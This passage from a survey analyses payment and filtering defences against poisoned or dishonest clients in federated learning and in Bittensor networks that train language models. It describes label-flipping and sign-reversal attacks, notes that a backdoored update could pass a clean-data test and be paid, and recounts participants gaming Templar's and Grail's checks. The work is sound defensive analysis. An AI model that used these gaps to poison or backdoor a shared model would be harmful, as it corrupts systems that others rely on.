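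Robust aggregation can also waste data that the server paid to attract. A server might offer a children's hospital extra money because no other client has similar patients. For the same reason, the hospital's update would differ from the others', and Krum or the median might ignore it. If the server paid only for accepted updates, the hospital might drop out or make its update look more typical.

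*FedSV* (Otmani, El-Azouzi and Labatut, 2025) describes an experiment in which robust aggregation excluded honest clients in this way. Each of the 20 clients held images of only three of the ten MNIST digits. When 20% of clients were malicious, those clients held half of the images of 0, 1 and 2. Multi-Krum, set to guard against 50% malicious clients, never selected the honest clients that held the other half, because their models were too far from the other clients' models. The shared model therefore learned nothing from anyone's images of those digits, and it was less accurate than when 40% of clients were malicious.

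### Paying only for updates that pass a test

*A Bayesian Incentive Mechanism for Poison-Resilient Federated Learning* (Commey, Sarpong and colleagues, 2025) combines payments with a filter. It treats each round as a Bayesian game, in which players lack some information about one another. Each client is either benevolent or malicious, and the server knows the share of malicious clients but not which ones they are. A client sends an honest or a poisoned update and gains its payment minus its cost.

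The server measures each returned model's loss, $L_i$, on a small private set of clean examples. It then pays

$$p_i = \begin{cases} R & \text{if } L_i < \tau \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

and averages only the models that pass. In the experiments, the reward $R$ is 10, every client's cost is 2, the threshold $\tau$ is 2.5, and the server has 200 examples.

An honest client whose update passes with probability $q$ gains $10q - 2$ on average, so taking part is individually rational if $q$ is above 20%. A client whose poisoned update never passes loses 2, so a client that cares only about money does better by being honest or staying out. A children's hospital whose honest update passed only 10% of the time would lose 1 per round on average, so individual rationality would not hold for it.

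The tests used 100 clients with non-IID data. Malicious clients changed every label to the next category, so that a 3 became a 4.

| Data | Malicious clients | Plain average | Krum | Payment mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30% | 95.3% | 85.3% | 97.0% |
| MNIST | 50% | 43.5% | 81.6% | 96.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30% | 80.7% | 73.7% | 81.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 50% | 35.4% | 0.3% | 80.7% |

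Krum's 0.3% accuracy is far below the 10% that random guessing among ten categories would give, although Commey and colleagues call it "near-random". Krum more likely selected attackers' models, which had learned to give the wrong label almost every time.

The high accuracy is evidence for the filter but not for the payments, because the simulated attackers flipped labels however little they earned. The paper does not list the attackers' measured earnings, and its totals are hard to reconcile with the claim that they lost money. With half the clients malicious on MNIST, it gives total revenue of 31,200, which is about what all 100 clients would earn over 40 rounds at the honest clients' average of 7.79 per round.

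The proof does not cover an attacker with an outside motive, such as a rival firm, because it includes only payments and costs. The filter would still block a rival's update that failed the test. But a backdoor affects only marked inputs, so an update containing one could pass a test on clean examples. The server would then pay the attacker 10 for planting it. Commey and colleagues leave backdoors to future work.

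The published rule would also reward free riders. A client could skip training, return the shared model unchanged, and pass whenever that model did. The threshold is lenient too. If the loss is cross-entropy, the usual choice for such classifiers, a model that gives all ten categories equal probability has a loss of about 2.30 and earns the full reward. The server could instead reward only improvements on the current model, but it would then reject more honest clients with unusual data.

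### Do contribution scores expose attackers?

A server that scores clients to set their payments could use the same scores to look for attackers. *An Exploratory Analysis on Users' Contributions in Federated Learning* (Huang, Talbi and colleagues, 2020) tested this with four clients, each holding 6,000 CIFAR-10 images. Up to three of the clients were attackers, which gave random wrong labels to between 10% and 100% of their images.

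The study compared clients' influence (the leave-one-out score), reputation (the share of five rounds in which the client's presence raised accuracy) and Shapley value. On average, all three scores were higher for honest clients than for attackers. The Shapley value separated the two groups most clearly and influence least clearly, perhaps because removing one of several attackers leaves the others in place.

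Huang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that incentive schemes do not necessarily detect malicious behaviour. Group averages do not show whether a server could pick out individual attackers. In later tests by Pejo and colleagues, a client with 75% random labels received the highest approximate Shapley value, which suggests that a server sometimes could not.

FedSV, the method of Otmani and colleagues, uses Shapley values to exclude attackers. In each round, the server estimates how much each client's model adds to accuracy on test data by sampling orders in which the clients could join. It pairs each order with its reverse, so a client that joins early in one joins late in the other, which makes the estimate steadier. The server then combines this estimate with the client's earlier scores, splits the clients into high-scoring and low-scoring groups, and averages only the high-scoring group's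 models.

In the tests, malicious clients reversed the signs of their models' parameters. With 40% malicious clients, FedSV did about as well as a version of Multi-Krum that was given the exact number of attackers. With 50%, Multi-Krum failed, while in each of 20 runs FedSV kept at least 80% of the accuracy achieved without an attack. FedSV does not need an honest majority because the server has test data. However, the paper describes only one test set, so the server may have selected clients using the same images later used to measure FedSV's accuracy.

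FedSV may also exclude honest clients when there is no attack. The server divides the clients only if two groups fit the scores better than one by at least a margin, $\lambda$. The experiments set $\lambda$ to zero, and two groups always fit at least as well as one. The formula would therefore have the server exclude the lower-scoring clients in every round, even if all were honest. The reported tests all had at least four malicious clients, so they did not cover this case.

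FedSV does not check sample counts either, although it uses them to weight the clients it keeps. A client with a good model could claim ten times its real data and gain extra influence. If the server also based payments on the scores, clients would have a reason to inflate their scores, as in the ACE attack.

### Reputation from several checks

MURIM, the method of Madabushi and colleagues, was designed for both liars and saboteurs. It uses the timing and outlier checks described earlier to give each client a reputation score. On each check, a client gets 1 if its behaviour is as expected, 0.5 if it is borderline and 0 otherwise. The server multiplies the two results and accumulates the product over many rounds. It pays clients for their contribution, speed and reputation, and an update that points against the shared model's direction lowers the contribution part of the payment.

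In one test with non-IID MNIST data and 500 clients, 50 of them liars, the server missed an average of 2.8 liars and removed no honest clients. The results against sabotage are less informative because the attack, which reversed and enlarged updates, did little damage even without a defence. It lowered accuracy by 0.87 percentage points under MURIM and 1.29 under plain averaging. The paper's claim of up to 85% more robustness matches a comparison with a method that adds privacy noise, under which accuracy fell by 5.92 points. The paper lists Krum as a baseline but gives no figures for it under these attacks.

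MURIM also gives more weight to updates that point in directions few clients share, so that unusual data is not lost. Suppose two hospitals' updates point the same way and a third is at right angles to them. With little smoothing, the formula gives the third about half the total weight. An attacker could get the same extra weight by choosing a direction that no honest client used, although the outlier check might catch this. Madabushi and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal guarantee of truthful reporting or of protection against collusion.

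### Cheating in networks that pay strangers

Templar, a project on the Bittensor blockchain, paid anonymous participants in digital tokens to train a 1.2-billion-parameter language model. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) describes its scoring system, Gauntlet, and a live run of 20,000 rounds. The setting resembles federated learning, but the participants train on public text. Validators, the machines that check the work, can therefore test an update on the data it was supposed to be trained on. A federated learning server could not do this with private hospital records.

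In each round, validators could test five participants' updates. They measured how much each update lowered the model's loss on random text and ranked the participants by the results. They then repeated the measurement on the text assigned to each participant. An update from genuine training should usually lower the loss more on the assigned text than on random text, while a copied update should do so only about half the time. A copier's score therefore tends towards zero, and so does its pay.

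Learn Bittensor's *τemplar*, an undated account of the project, describes participants who copied others' updates and some who switched off their machines after earning good scores. One Christmas Day, someone disrupted the whole network by sending updates with very large values. The developers spent 48 hours fixing the problem and then strengthened the defences.

| Form of cheating | Gauntlet's countermeasure |
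|---|---|
| Copying another participant's update | Comparing the update's effect on assigned and random text |
| Registering one machine many times | Squaring scores before dividing the rewards |
| Stopping work after earning a good score | Frequent quick checks, each of which cuts the score by 25% if the participant fails |
| Sending enormous values | Rescaling every update to the same size |

Rewarding participants in proportion to the square of their scores makes it unprofitable for one participant to split into several. If one participant scores 10 and ten others score 1 each, the first earns ten times as much as the others combined. But an honest participant with half the score of another earns only a quarter as much, which could drive away small contributors with useful data.

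Lidin and colleagues report that rescaling greatly reduced the influence of faulty or malicious participants, but they give no figures. Neither account links the rescaling to the Christmas attack. They assume that everyone's data is IID, so that honest updates have similar sizes. They acknowledge that the system is still vulnerable to sabotage that the scores do not detect, and to a single bad update sent before a participant's score falls.

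A larger run, with results announced in March 2026, used Gauntlet to train a model with 72 billion parameters. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, count at least 70 participants over the whole run. On average, 24.4 participants sent updates in each round, and the system used 16.9 of those updates. It left out some for poor quality or suspected copying and others because it accepted at most 20, but the paper does not give the number in each group. The finished model performed about as well as LLaMA-2-70B, an older model from Meta, so any cheating did not prevent useful training. How much the scoring helped is unknown, because there was no comparison run without Gauntlet.

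After that run, the network switched to a contest for efficient training code. According to TAO Daily's *Why is Templar (SN3) Currently Burning 95% to 100% of Miner Emissions?*, the network withholds all participants' rewards if it detects gaming, which would also punish an honest leader. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) reports that by April 2026 the original developers had left and the network had been renamed Teutonic.

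Participants also found gaps in the checks on a sister network, Grail, which pays people to generate a model's practice answers for later training. Templar Research's *grail-v0* describes two ways they passed a test of the model's internal calculations without producing the answers honestly. The developers added a statistical check on the text itself. A participant who fails the original test is banned for about two hours. The new check sometimes flags honest work, so it leads to a ban only when many of a participant's answers fail. Some attacks are "not yet formally eliminated".

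In another Bittensor network, validators rerun part of a participant's work without warning, as Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues (2025) describe in *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)*. The paper also proposes a method based on Shapley values for detecting cheats, but the network's first release did not include it.

These accounts come mostly from the networks' own developers and supporters, and none gives the number of participants who cheated. Payments may also depend less on good work than the scoring rules suggest. *Bittensor Protocol* (2025) analysed nearly two years of data from across Bittensor and found that the size of a participant's token stake strongly predicted its earnings, while its performance score had only a weak effect.
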